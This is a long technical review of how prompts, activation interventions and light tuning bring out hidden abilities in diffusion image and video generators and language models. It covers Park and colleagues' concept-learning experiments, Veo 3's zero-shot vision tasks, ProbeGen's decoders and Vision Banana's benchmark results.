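Park and colleagues suspected that a model acquired the ability at the turn, while its pictures were still wrong. They chose a setting with muted colours, trained the model five times with different random seeds, and tested the saved copies with two alternatives to the ordinary prompt.

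One was overprompting, which exaggerates the colour values. Where training had used (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for blue, they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), which is 4.5 times as far from neutral grey. The other method kept the prompt and changed the network's internal encoding of it, $a$, to

$$a' = a + \alpha\, a_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, a_{\text{large}}$$

where $a_{\text{blue}}$ and $a_{\text{large}}$ are the parts of the encoding that lie in the directions for "blue" and "large", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change.

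| Method | Settings tried | Success at drawing small blue circles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | From about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Overprompting | 5 | From about 6,000 steps in every run |
| Changed internal encoding | 16 | From about 6,000 steps in every run |

Overprompting changes only the input, so it is still a prompt-only test. The prompts defined in training could not reach the ability, but some other prompts could. A tester who kept to the normal range of values would have recorded a complete failure in some runs.

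The comparison slightly favours the alternatives to ordinary prompting. For overprompting, Park and colleagues report the best of five settings. One of the five was the ordinary prompt, so overprompting could never score lower than ordinary prompting. But the same settings failed on copies of the model saved well before 6,000 steps. These early copies serve as a control, showing that exaggerated blue does not produce small blue circles until the network has learned something that makes them possible.

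The network may have learned only a faint response to colour, which the exaggeration then amplified. Park and colleagues tested a related idea with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely by magnifying the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. If the response to the prompt had been growing gradually, strong guidance should have smoothed out the turn. But the turn stayed sharp at every strength they tried, and guidance helped only after it. This result is evidence for a sudden change, though it doesn't show how complete the ability was when it first appeared.

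### Learning the ability, then connecting the prompt to it

Park and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two phases. The network first learns to control colour and size separately, which gives it the competence to produce the unseen combination. It then learns to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability, so that its performance matches its competence. The first phase ended at nearly the same step in all five runs, but the second varied in length and sometimes did not finish.

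In the network, a small module translates the prompt's numbers into the internal encoding, and the rest does the drawing. To test this account, Park and colleagues patched earlier copies of the network with the module from the end of training. In some runs, the patched copies drew small blue circles from ordinary prompts at about the point in training where overprompting began to work. The drawing part was evidently ready by then and lacked only a better translation. In other runs, the patch failed. Some failures are to be expected, because in runs that never learned to respond to ordinary prompts, even the final module doesn't translate them properly. Even so, Park and colleagues conclude only that the two parts might have separate roles in some runs.

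Incomplete captions can delay the point at which ordinary prompts reach an ability. In another experiment, models trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles were tested on drawing blue triangles. When Park and colleagues removed the colour from half of the prompts for red triangles, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. When they removed the colour from all of these prompts, the models drew red triangles whatever colour the prompt requested. Park and colleagues compare this to a real-world example in which the generator PixArt-α drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". People seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so a model gets little training in separating the fruit from its colour.

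### Women with hats

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as gender, smiling and hats. They withheld the photographs of women with hats and trained the same kind of model on the rest, at 64 by 64 pixels, for 2 million steps. Ordinary prompts for a woman with a hat never worked, and the pictures ended up close to women without hats. Changing the internal encoding did produce women with hats, and accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. A developer may therefore stop training before the second phase finishes.

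This case is more worrying for an evaluator because the ability was still hidden in the final model, but it involves only a single pair of features in a small network. In a similar test with smiling women, the path again turned towards the correct corner, but the model had not fully reached it by the end of training. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly synthetic and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. They hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly and consistently, and that ordinary prompts may not bring these abilities out.

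A follow-up with several of the same researchers puts part of the account on a mathematical footing. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, studied networks that learn to copy lists of numbers. Each concept has its own cluster of training examples, and the test point combines them all. In a one-layer network, the error in concept $p$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-a_p t}$, with

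$$a_p = v_p + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}$$

where $\mu_p$ is the strength of the concept's signal, $v_p$ the variance of its examples and $s$ the number of concepts. The network therefore learns strong and varied concepts first. Deeper networks moved towards the correct combination, swung back towards a training cluster and then returned. Accuracy on unseen combinations also dipped during the training of a diffusion model, so a test of one saved copy could miss an ability that had shown itself earlier. The theory covers the order of learning but not the gap between prompts and interventions.

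### Weak links in larger image generators

Park and colleagues tried overprompting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave examples where it helped with unusual combinations, but they reported no systematic scores. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence about the same generator in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*. The generator often gives objects the wrong colours when asked for something like "a red book and a yellow vase". Zarei and colleagues froze the image network and adjusted only the encoding of the prompt to reduce the denoising error on good pictures of the requested scene. An automated score for correct colours rose from 0.36 to 0.75, and the score for textures rose from 0.43 to 0.73.

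The image network can therefore draw many scenes that its normal prompts fail to produce. However, Zarei and colleagues fitted each encoding to pictures of the scene they were testing, so the encoding may have carried information from those pictures. They also trained a single linear transformation on a small set of captioned pictures and applied it to every prompt, which is less open to this objection. The transformation raised the colour score by about 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the individually fitted encodings.

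The closest large-scale parallel to overprompting is a method that involves no training, described by Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*. They tested it on newer generators with prompts such as "a carrot riding a swing". The method spreads the encodings of the prompt's words about 30% further apart along the main directions of variation, with a correction to keep the overall meaning. For single objects with unusual properties, human ratings of Stable Diffusion 3.0 rose from 33.3 to 85.2, and ratings from the language model GPT-4o rose from 49.4 to 89.8. For complex scenes with several objects, GPT-4o's ratings rose only from 70.0 to 74.4. Kang and colleagues compared several amounts of spreading on the same benchmark, and 30% did best, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

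*ORCA* (2026) also argues that recent generators mix up attributes because their text and image representations are poorly aligned, not because information is missing. To fix this, it adds an alignment target during the generator's training. Better pictures from a generator trained this way can't show that an existing generator already had the ability.

### Hidden states in language models

Some language models show a similar delay between learning something and using it in their output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined saved copies of Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, using phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". At step 512 of about 143,000, a linear probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model could identify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice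 of verb was still at chance. Substituting the output layer from any other intermediate copy did not help, so the information was in a form that no version of that layer could yet use. The gap was largest in roughly the first 1% of training and later closed on several tasks. This is good evidence that a large model can learn something before it can express it, but a weak reason to expect the same gap in a finished model.

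Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that Pythia models of the same size acquired abilities at very different times depending on the random seed. This need not conflict with the steady 6,000 steps in the circle experiment, because they tested with ordinary prompts, and the timing of success with ordinary prompts varied there too. They also patched attention patterns, which control how much the network draws on each earlier word, from one saved copy of a model into the copy before it. The earlier copy could then do the task. They conclude that it had lacked a necessary component, which is almost the opposite of what Park and colleagues infer from their own patch. Patching alone can't settle the question, because a patch can either connect an ability that is already there or supply a missing part of it.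 Overprompting is stronger evidence of a hidden ability because it adds nothing to the network.

Intervention does not always succeed in finished models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors, which push activations in a chosen direction, to language models without reasoning training. A reasoning model determined when to apply them. This closed about 76% of the performance gap to models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to models trained on another model's worked solutions. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in a base model's activations that made the reasoning version go back and correct itself, but did not do so in the base model.

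An intervention may also produce the right output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods push activations outside their natural range, where they can activate such pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted these pathways in language models and found that, on one task, between 81% and 100% of an optimized intervention's successes ran mainly through them. Park and colleagues did not optimize their interventions in this way, but they used values well outside the training range, so the network may have drawn its small blue circles by a different route from the one it would later use for ordinary prompts. An attacker who can intervene still gets the output by either route.

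## Asking image and video generators for masks, depth maps and counts

A customer of a commercial image or video generator can change the prompt and the uploaded picture, but cannot probe the model's activations or patch its layers. Several research groups have tested how much perceptual ability the prompt and picture can bring out. With only a prompt, some generators outline figures in paintings and comics better than specialist software does. Others return pictures that no scoring program can use, although rewording the prompt sometimes fixes this.

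### Veo 3 on 62 visual tasks

Google's video generator Veo 3 produces an eight-second video from a text instruction and a picture, which it uses as the first frame. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the model's vision by writing instructions that described the answer as something that happens on screen. To test edge detection, for example, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines and everything else to fade away.

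Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, generating 12 videos for each and judging by eye how many solved it. Veo 3 succeeded every time at removing blur, 92% of the time at detecting edges, 58% at marking the tip of a branch, 33% at segmentation and 8% at colorizing a photograph. They take any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it can do the task reliably. A single success in 12 is convincing when luck is very unlikely to produce it, as with an accurate edge map, but not when a task has only a few possible answers.

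The researchers also ran larger tests on seven tasks, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. They usually generated ten videos per picture and kept the best result.

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for specialist software |
| Segmentation of one to three large objects | 0.74 intersection over union | 0.73 for Google's image generator Nano Banana |
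| Extracting the right number of animals, from one to nine | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Mazes on a 5-by-5 grid | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

A model that guesses can still score well when it is judged on the best of ten attempts. With nine possible animal counts, ten random guesses would include the right one 69% of the time. For segmentation, Wiedemer and colleagues also picked the best frame of each video by checking it against the correct answer, which a user without the answer could not do.

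More attempts do not help when a model consistently makes the same mistake. When Veo 3 had to infer a rotation or reflection from one pair of pictures and apply it to another object, it did worse than chance. Taking a majority vote over more attempts lowered the score further, because the model tended to use the wrong axis.

Veo 3's failures included depth and surface normals. It could separate foreground from background but did not shade intermediate distances, and it gave similar surfaces different colours. However, the prompts required it to follow a colour key at the side of the picture, so it may have had trouble with the key as well as the geometry. Wiedemer and colleagues regard all their scores as lower bounds, because another prompt or starting picture might have produced better ones.

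### The language model that rewrites prompts

Some of Veo 3's successes may be due to a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues tested the two models as one system, and they acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as a small Sudoku.

As a check, the researchers gave key tasks directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can read images. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the robot navigation task or the symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so the rewriter probably didn't supply Veo 3's solutions to them. But the check covers only a few tasks. Gemini also did better than Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as text characters, so at least part of its difficulty was in reading the picture.

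Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) raised the same doubt about OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 in *Thinking with Video*. Sora 2 gave the correct spoken answer to 92% of a sample of competition mathematics problems, but it had trouble showing fully correct working on screen. They concluded that the reasoning may come from the prompt rewriter. This objection applies less to masks, because a rewritten prompt can name an object but can hardly describe its exact outline. Whether the ability comes from the rewriter or the video model also matters less when evaluating the whole product, because users get both.

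### From a generated picture to a score

In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) compared generators more directly with specialist software. Their test suite, ProbeGen, covers 20 models and 11 existing benchmarks (six for segmentation, four for depth and one for counting). They drew 500 images from each benchmark and gave every generator the same prompts. A fixed program, the decoder, then turned each generated picture into a mask, a depth map or a count.

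In one of their examples, the target is "the source of the dairy we eat" in a photograph that contains a cow. The prompt tells the generator, Google's Nano Banana 2, to segment the target by making it pure white and everything else pure black. The model has to identify the cow from the phrase and paint its silhouette in the right place. The result is still an ordinary colour picture, often with soft edges. The decoder converts it to greyscale and uses Otsu's method to find the brightness level that best separates dark pixels from light ones. The light pixels become the mask, which the decoder compares with a human annotator's mask using intersection over union.

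To estimate depth in the same photograph, the prompt would ask for a greyscale map in which brighter means closer. A shade of grey has no unit, so the decoder fits a scale $s$ and a shift $t$ to each picture:

$$(s^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{s,t} \sum_i \left(s\,\hat d_i + t - d_i\right)^2$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the grey value at pixel $i$ and $d_i$ the true depth value. It then measures the relative error of the rescaled map. Because the fit uses the true depths, a map that is too pale or too dark overall loses nothing. The test therefore measures only relative depth.

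To count the cows in a photograph, a user would prompt the generator to put a small red dot on each one. The decoder keeps the bright red pixels, discards any that were already red in the original photograph, and counts the remaining spots of roughly the right size and shape.

The decoder can matter as much as the generator. Di and colleagues tried eight ways of counting dots in the same generated pictures. A simple method that counted connected red patches was wrong by 38 objects on average, and the method they adopted was wrong by 5. They chose its settings using images with known counts, so the counting test used a small amount of labelled data as well as a prompt. The choice of decoder mattered much less for segmentation, where four ways of extracting masks gave average scores between 67.3 and 68.8. However, they compared these only on Nano Banana 2, one of the generators that follow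 the format best.

### Where generators beat specialist software

The table shows segmentation scores on four of the benchmarks, as average intersection over union in percent. In the first row, a language model that can read images reasons about the request and directs SAM 3, a dedicated segmentation program. SAMTok, in the second row, is a language model adapted to produce masks. Its training included the benchmark in the last column.

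| System | Requests that need reasoning | Paintings | Manga | Ordinary descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 77.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 70.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 (open-weight) | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
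| Flux.2-dev (open-weight) | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 | 30.9 |

The two Nano Banana models scored highest on paintings and on requests that need reasoning, such as the one about dairy. On manga they scored three times as high as the better specialist. Di and colleagues consider the art results the clearest evidence of a general ability, because masks of paintings and comics can make up only a tiny part of a generator's training data. The argument is fair, but the developers have not disclosed the data. The comparison also shows only that these generators handle unfamiliar material better than these specialists do, and a program trained to segment manga might outperform both groups.

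Specialist models were still more accurate at estimating depth. On photographs of indoor rooms, Depth Anything V2 had a relative error of 4.5%, compared with 11.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 12.3% for Nano Banana Pro. It was also faster, processing 828 images a minute on one graphics card, while Qwen-Edit-2511 processed 1.5. The difference in speed is much smaller for difficult segmentation requests, because the system built around SAM 3 processes only two or three images a minute.

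The models ranked differently on counting. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which writes down a number, was off by 4.4 objects on average, compared with 7.3 for Nano Banana 2 and 16.7 for the specialist model CountGD++. But Nano Banana 2 had a lower root mean square error (15.5) than Gemini (23.7) because it made fewer very large mistakes. Seedream 4.5, Seedream 5.0, Flux.2-dev and Qwen-Edit-2511 produced no usable dots.

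### How wording and pictures change the result

Di and colleagues tested three versions of the segmentation prompt on 100 images with ordinary descriptions. The shortest version is just "Segment" followed by the description. The standard version adds that the target should be pure white and everything else pure black. The longest also specifies sharp edges without shades of grey.

| Generator | Shortest prompt | With the black-and-white format | With sharp edges too |
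|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 24.6 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 11.6 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 8.0 | 40.1 | 37.5 |

GPT-Image-2's score more than doubles with the added words, even though they contain no information about where the object is. The decoder always treats the light part of the picture as the mask, so if a generator responds to the shortest prompt by cutting out the object and placing it on a white background, the decoder selects the background and even a perfect outline scores close to zero. Nano Banana 2 apparently uses the expected format without being instructed to.

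The size of the improvement is uncertain. With the standard prompt, GPT-Image-2 scored 52.5 on these 100 images but 37.9 on the full set of 500. Still, three generators improved by more than 24 points each, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Veo 3's performance also depends on how the prompt is worded. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts for completing a symmetrical pattern on a grid. On random patterns, the single-attempt success rate ranged from 4%, when they asked for a realistic animation that completed the pattern, to 68%, when they told the model to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis. In the segmentation task, requesting a green background instead of a white one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74. They suggest that the many green-screen videos in circulation may explain this.

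The starting picture is part of the prompt too. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Veo 3.1 to show which of three buckets a ball would land in after rolling down a set of ramps. When the scene was a line drawing, it was right 41.3% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 59.3% after they had an image editor turn the ball into a billiard ball and the lines into wooden shelves, keeping the layout the same.

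Geirhos and colleagues checked that editing the pictures had not made the puzzles easier. They also tried versions that looked three-dimensional but had unnatural textures. Most models did not improve significantly on these, so the gain seems to come from realism. Realism also helped more than repetition, since a majority vote over 20 videos of the line drawing reached only 50.0%.

### Finding the target, keeping the picture aligned and obeying the format

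Di and colleagues conclude that a generator must do all three of the following to succeed at these tasks. It must identify the right target (which they call "semantic grounding"), keep everything in the same place as in the original picture ("spatial faithfulness"), and produce a strict mask, depth map or set of dots ("output-format discipline").

OpenAI's older generators, GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5, answered in the right format but redrew the scene, sometimes shifting objects and sometimes inventing details, such as different designs on a row of bottle caps. Even small shifts can sharply lower a mask's score. If a generator paints a perfectly shaped mask of a square 100 pixels wide but places it 50 pixels too far to the right, the intersection over union is 0.33. For a fence post 10 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 10 pixels brings the score to zero. The generator may have recognized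 the post and drawn its shape correctly, but it gets the same score as a generator that missed the post entirely.

Di and colleagues suggest that the fitted scale and shift compensate for much of this misalignment in depth maps. That seems doubtful, since the fit changes depth values without moving any pixels. More likely, depth maps are less affected because distance changes gradually across most surfaces, so a slightly displaced map is still roughly right.

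Video generators have a similar weakness. Wiedemer and colleagues note that Veo 3 tends to keep animating a scene after it has solved the task, which can spoil the last frame. They sometimes got better results by giving the model something harmless to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that most video models do not reliably keep the camera still when asked, so it relaxes its scoring.

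Format failures can look even more like a complete lack of ability. ByteDance's Seedream models often returned a stylized or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph. Seedream 4.5 gave usable depth maps but no usable masks, and its successor, Seedream 5.0, did the reverse. A change in which instructions the model follows is a simpler explanation than the newer model having learned to find objects and lost its knowledge of distance, though that is also possible.

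Di and colleagues also tested four open-weight models, BAGEL, OmniGen2, Lance and UNO, which returned little more than recoloured copies of the input for every prompt. They blame poor instruction-following. This may be right, but the unusable pictures are equally consistent with the models being unable to find the object. GPT-Image-2's score rose when the prompt specified the format, which is evidence of a hidden ability, but there is no such evidence for these four models.

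Some failures are in judging whether the target is present at all. In *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed three open-weight image editors to paint everything matching a phrase black, or to leave the picture white if nothing matched. The editors tended to paint something even when nothing matched. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best editor scored 0.09 at telling whether the object was present. A test limited to objects known to be in the picture would miss this weakness.

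### Conflicting results on surface normals

Di and colleagues also asked the generators for surface normal maps, in which the red, green and blue channels give the three components of each direction. None of the generators produced these reliably. Nano Banana and GPT-Image produced maps that looked plausible but were entirely inaccurate. Di and colleagues call the task unsolved in zero-shot settings.

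A study from four months earlier had found otherwise. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, 2026) tested three open-weight editors on 654 photographs of indoor rooms, also without training them. The table compares the results with those of two systems trained for the task, Marigold (a fine-tuned diffusion model) and Vision Banana (the tuned version of Nano Banana Pro).

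| System | Training for surface normals by the testers | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed-Image-Edit | None | 17.7° | 11.1° |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | None | 20.5° | 13.9° |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | None | 67.9° | 64.3° |
| Vision Banana | Yes | 17.8° | 8.9° |
| Marigold | Yes | 20.9° | 11.1° |

Qwen-Edit-2511 is one of the generators that failed in ProbeGen. The two groups probably got different results because they asked for the map and interpreted it differently. Liu and colleagues described the colours in words: pinkish-red for surfaces facing left, light green for those facing up, and light blue or purple for those facing the camera. They also allowed for editors that might consistently use a different convention.

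A surface normal has three components between −1 and 1, and the usual colour code is

$$\text{RGB} = \frac{\mathbf{n} + 1}{2}$$

If the second axis points up, a level floor has the normal (0, 1, 0), which is encoded as the color (0.5, 1, 0.5), a light green. If an editor's second axis points down, it paints the floor (0.5, 0, 0.5), a purple. A decoder that expects the usual code then interprets the floor as a ceiling, a 180-degree error, even if the editor got the room's geometry exactly right. Liu and colleagues therefore tried all 48 ways of reordering and reversing the axes on five images with known answers, and applied the best one to the whole dataset.

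Choosing the best of 48 readings could make a bad map look good, but LongCat went through the same procedure and still had an error of 68 degrees. It often drew stylized pictures instead of normal maps. Yang and colleagues used the same calibration and got nearly the same mean errors, 17.7 degrees for FireRed and 20.2 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Di and colleagues do not report such a calibration, and it might not have helped, since they say the maps in their test got the geometry wrong as well as the colour code. Their conclusion is still too broad, because at least two open-weight editors can estimate surface normals from a prompt and five labelled images.

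Liu and colleagues found the same mixture of perception and formatting problems in segmentation. They asked the editors to paint each category in a street scene a different colour, and listed only the categories present. With 19 categories, Qwen-Edit-2511 reached a mean intersection over union of 25.7%, compared with 69.9% for Vision Banana. With seven broader categories, Qwen-Edit-2511 reached 49.5%. Some errors were objects painted in the right place but the wrong colour, which the decoder counts as misses.

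### Depth examples in Qwen's training

Qwen-Edit-2511 had the best depth scores of any generator in ProbeGen. Its relative error was 5.6% on indoor rooms and 8.9% on street scenes, where it beat all three specialists. Di and colleagues warn against treating this as an ability that emerged from learning to edit pictures. They treat the depth score as close to that of a supervised model because the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes the model family, lists depth estimation among the tasks its developers added to training. The report predates the 2511 version, but there is no obvious reason to think the later editor lost this training.

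The two studies of open-weight editors overlook this. Liu and colleagues write that none of their three editors received depth supervision, and Yang and colleagues write that neither of the two they tested for depth was trained for it. For Qwen, both statements conflict with the developers' account. Their technical report mentions depth only as an example of the computer vision tasks they added, so surface normals may have been among them too. The good results on normals show that the editor can estimate them when prompted, but not how it learned to. The same uncertainty applies to the closed models.

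Even with this training, Qwen can look poor at depth. Liu and colleagues measured an error of 17.6% on indoor rooms with the same editor, three times the figure in ProbeGen. Part of the reason may be how the decoder converts brightness to depth. A map in which brighter means closer can follow distance or its inverse, and the two differ greatly in scenes with a long view. If a street stretches from 5 to 80 metres, a car at 10 metres should have 93% of full brightness on the distance scale but only 47% on the inverse scale. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen-Image-Edit on street scenes, its error was 9.3% with the grey values fitted to inverse distance and 32.9% with them fitted to distance.

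## Light instruction tuning of Nano Banana Pro and other generators

Developers can train a generator to represent distance with a fixed code, so that testers don't have to guess what its shades of grey mean. The forerunner was Marigold, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned in 2023 on synthetic scenes to turn photographs into depth maps. Gabeur and colleagues object that this kind of full fine-tuning, without image-generation data, makes a model lose its other abilities. With Vision Banana, which Google DeepMind presented in April 2026, they tried to teach a generator several vision tasks at once while keeping its ability to generate images.

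Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with correct responses. Developers of language models use it to turn a network that only continues text into one that does what the user asks. Gabeur and colleagues applied it to Nano Banana Pro by adding vision tasks to the model's original training data "at a very low ratio", so it still trained mostly on image generation. The segmentation masks for pictures from the web came from Google's in-house models, and the depth and surface normals for synthetic scenes came from rendering software. The team calls its results zero-shot because it left out the training data of every benchmark it tested on, although Vision Banana had been trained on all the tasks.

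Gabeur and colleagues do not disclose the mixing ratio of the training data, the number of examples or the amount of compute used. Even a tiny share of a huge training mixture could be millions of pictures, so their description of the tuning as "lightweight" is hard to check.

### From colours to measurements

One of their prompts asks for a segmentation of a photograph of a cat near an exit sign, with the cat's ears in orange (255, 165, 0), the exit sign in blue (0, 0, 255) and the background in purple (125, 0, 125). A short program then assigns each pixel of the result to the nearest of the three colours, so slight colour errors don't affect the segmentation. For example, a pixel of (240, 150, 20) is 29 units from the orange, 216 from the purple and 368 from the blue, so it counts as part of an ear.

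Instance segmentation, such as separating five dogs, needs a different prompt because the user may not know in advance how many dogs there are. The prompt names only the category and the background colour, and the model picks a different colour for each dog. A clustering program then recovers the masks and discards specks that cover less than 0.02% of the picture.

Depth needs a code that can express metres. Gabeur and colleagues convert a distance $d$ in metres to a number between 0 and 1:

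$$f(d) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

The number marks a position on a path that runs from black to white along the edges of the cube of all possible colours. The first 4.1 metres take up half the path, and 10 metres lies three quarters of the way along. In the photograph of the Kinkaku-ji temple, the true distance of 12.87 metres corresponds to 0.809 and the model's estimate of 13.71 metres to 0.822. The model's colour was therefore off by about 1.3% of the path's length.

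The code is more precise for nearby things, where accuracy usually matters more, for example when a robot reaches for a cup. An error of 1% of the path changes a distance of 2 metres by about 9 centimetres, but a distance of 50 metres by 9 to 15 metres.

For surface normals, Vision Banana learned one fixed assignment of directions to colours, so the tester doesn't have to try 48 possible readings of the colours, as Liu and colleagues did with untuned editors.

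### Scores against specialist models

The table shows segmentation scores out of 100. The first three rows use versions of intersection over union. The last row combines mask quality with accuracy in detecting whether the object is present.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the benchmark's data | Best rival trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
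| RefCOCOg (descriptions of objects) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| ReasonSeg (requests that need reasoning) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| SA-Co/Gold (separate objects) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

Vision Banana did better than every other model that had not trained on the benchmark's data. Models that had trained on it did much better than Vision Banana on three of the four benchmarks.

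Two of the scores depend on a helper language model. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each indirect request into a plain description of the object. SAM 3 had the same helper, so that comparison is fair. The comparison on SA-Co/Gold is unfair because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first decided for Vision Banana whether the object was in the picture. Most of the benchmark's questions concern absent objects, and Gabeur and colleagues did not train Vision Banana to return an empty mask.

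Gemini's judgments about whether an object is present account for most of Vision Banana's lead over the specialist DINO-X. The combined score is the mask score multiplied by a measure of how accurate those judgments are. On masks alone, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and DINO-X scored 55.2. On presence, Gemini scored 0.84, while DINO-X, which had no such help, scored 0.38. With Gemini's help, DINO-X would have had a combined score of about 46, nearly the same as Vision Banana's. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that a language model would have helped the earlier systems too.

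The Vision Banana paper attributes part of the model's remaining shortfall against SAM 3 to the benchmark, whose reference masks came from SAM. Vision Banana's masks tend to be slightly smaller and finer, which lowers its score when the test demands a very close match. But the model also made clear mistakes, merging neighbouring pieces of furniture and outlining each person separately when asked for "the crowd".

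Across six datasets, 88.2% of Vision Banana's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with 82.3% for UniK3D, the best specialist with scores on all six. On the four datasets where Depth Anything 3 has scores, Vision Banana led 92.9% to 91.8%. Vision Banana was not given the camera's optical properties, which Depth Anything 3 requires, and the only depth data used in its tuning was synthetic.

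Those averages include some weak results on street scenes. On nuScenes, a collection of driving data, Vision Banana scored 64.3% and UniK3D 84.0%. On KITTI, another driving dataset, Depth Anything 3 scored about four points higher than Vision Banana. This may be partly because the colour code uses such a small range of colours for long distances.

Surface normals follow a similar pattern. Vision Banana's mean error over three indoor datasets was 15.5 degrees, compared with 16.6 for the best specialist, Lotus-2. At least one specialist had a lower mean error on each dataset, but Vision Banana had the lowest average because it did fairly well on all three.

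### Vision Banana and the untuned model

Gabeur and colleagues had people compare pictures from Vision Banana and Nano Banana Pro to check whether image generation had become worse. Vision Banana won 53.5% of the comparisons for pictures generated from text and 47.8% for edited photographs. Both results are close to an even split, so people noticed little, if any, decline in quality.

The tuning improved depth estimation more than segmentation, which Nano Banana Pro could already do well. In the prompt-only tests by Di and colleagues, it scored 70.2 on segmentation requests that need reasoning. The score rose to 79.3 with tuning, though some of that gain may come from Gemini's rewriting. On indoor rooms, Nano Banana Pro's relative depth error with prompts alone was 12.3%, even after the decoder had fitted the scale to the true depths. Vision Banana's error was 8.1%, in metres and with no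 fitting.

The biggest change was in surface normals, which Di and colleagues could not get reliably from any generator by prompting. After tuning, the mean error on a dataset of indoor rooms was 17.8 degrees, close to the 16.4 degrees achieved by DSINE, the best specialist on that dataset. Calibrated prompting of the untuned editor FireRed worked equally well, but a prompt-only test of Nano Banana Pro would have badly underestimated what it could do after a little training.

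Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the internal representations it needed, and that tuning only unlocked them. But they report no control model, and another model supplied the segmentation masks, so their results cannot show how much of the ability existed before tuning and how much the tuning added.

### A public version of the recipe

Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, built a version from public parts. They started from FLUX.2 Klein, a pair of open-weight generators with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and updated the whole denoising network using 2.1 million training pairs. Vision tasks made up 72% of the training samples, far from a "very low ratio". With some benchmark data added, training took 79 hours on 32 GPUs (about 2,500 GPU-hours) for the larger model and about 1,200 GPU-hours for the smaller one. That is feasible for a university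 group, but it is a much larger elicitation effort than that of Du and colleagues, who got credible surface normals from Stable Diffusion with 250 labelled images.

The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 on Cityscapes in a single attempt, about the same as SAM 3. Jadon and colleagues also ran it 20 times on each picture, with different colours assigned to the categories each time, and took a majority vote for every pixel. This raised the score to 73.9, above Vision Banana's 69.9. The open model remained well behind Vision Banana on RefCOCOg (57.4 against 73.8) and SA-Co/Gold (37.4 against 47.5).

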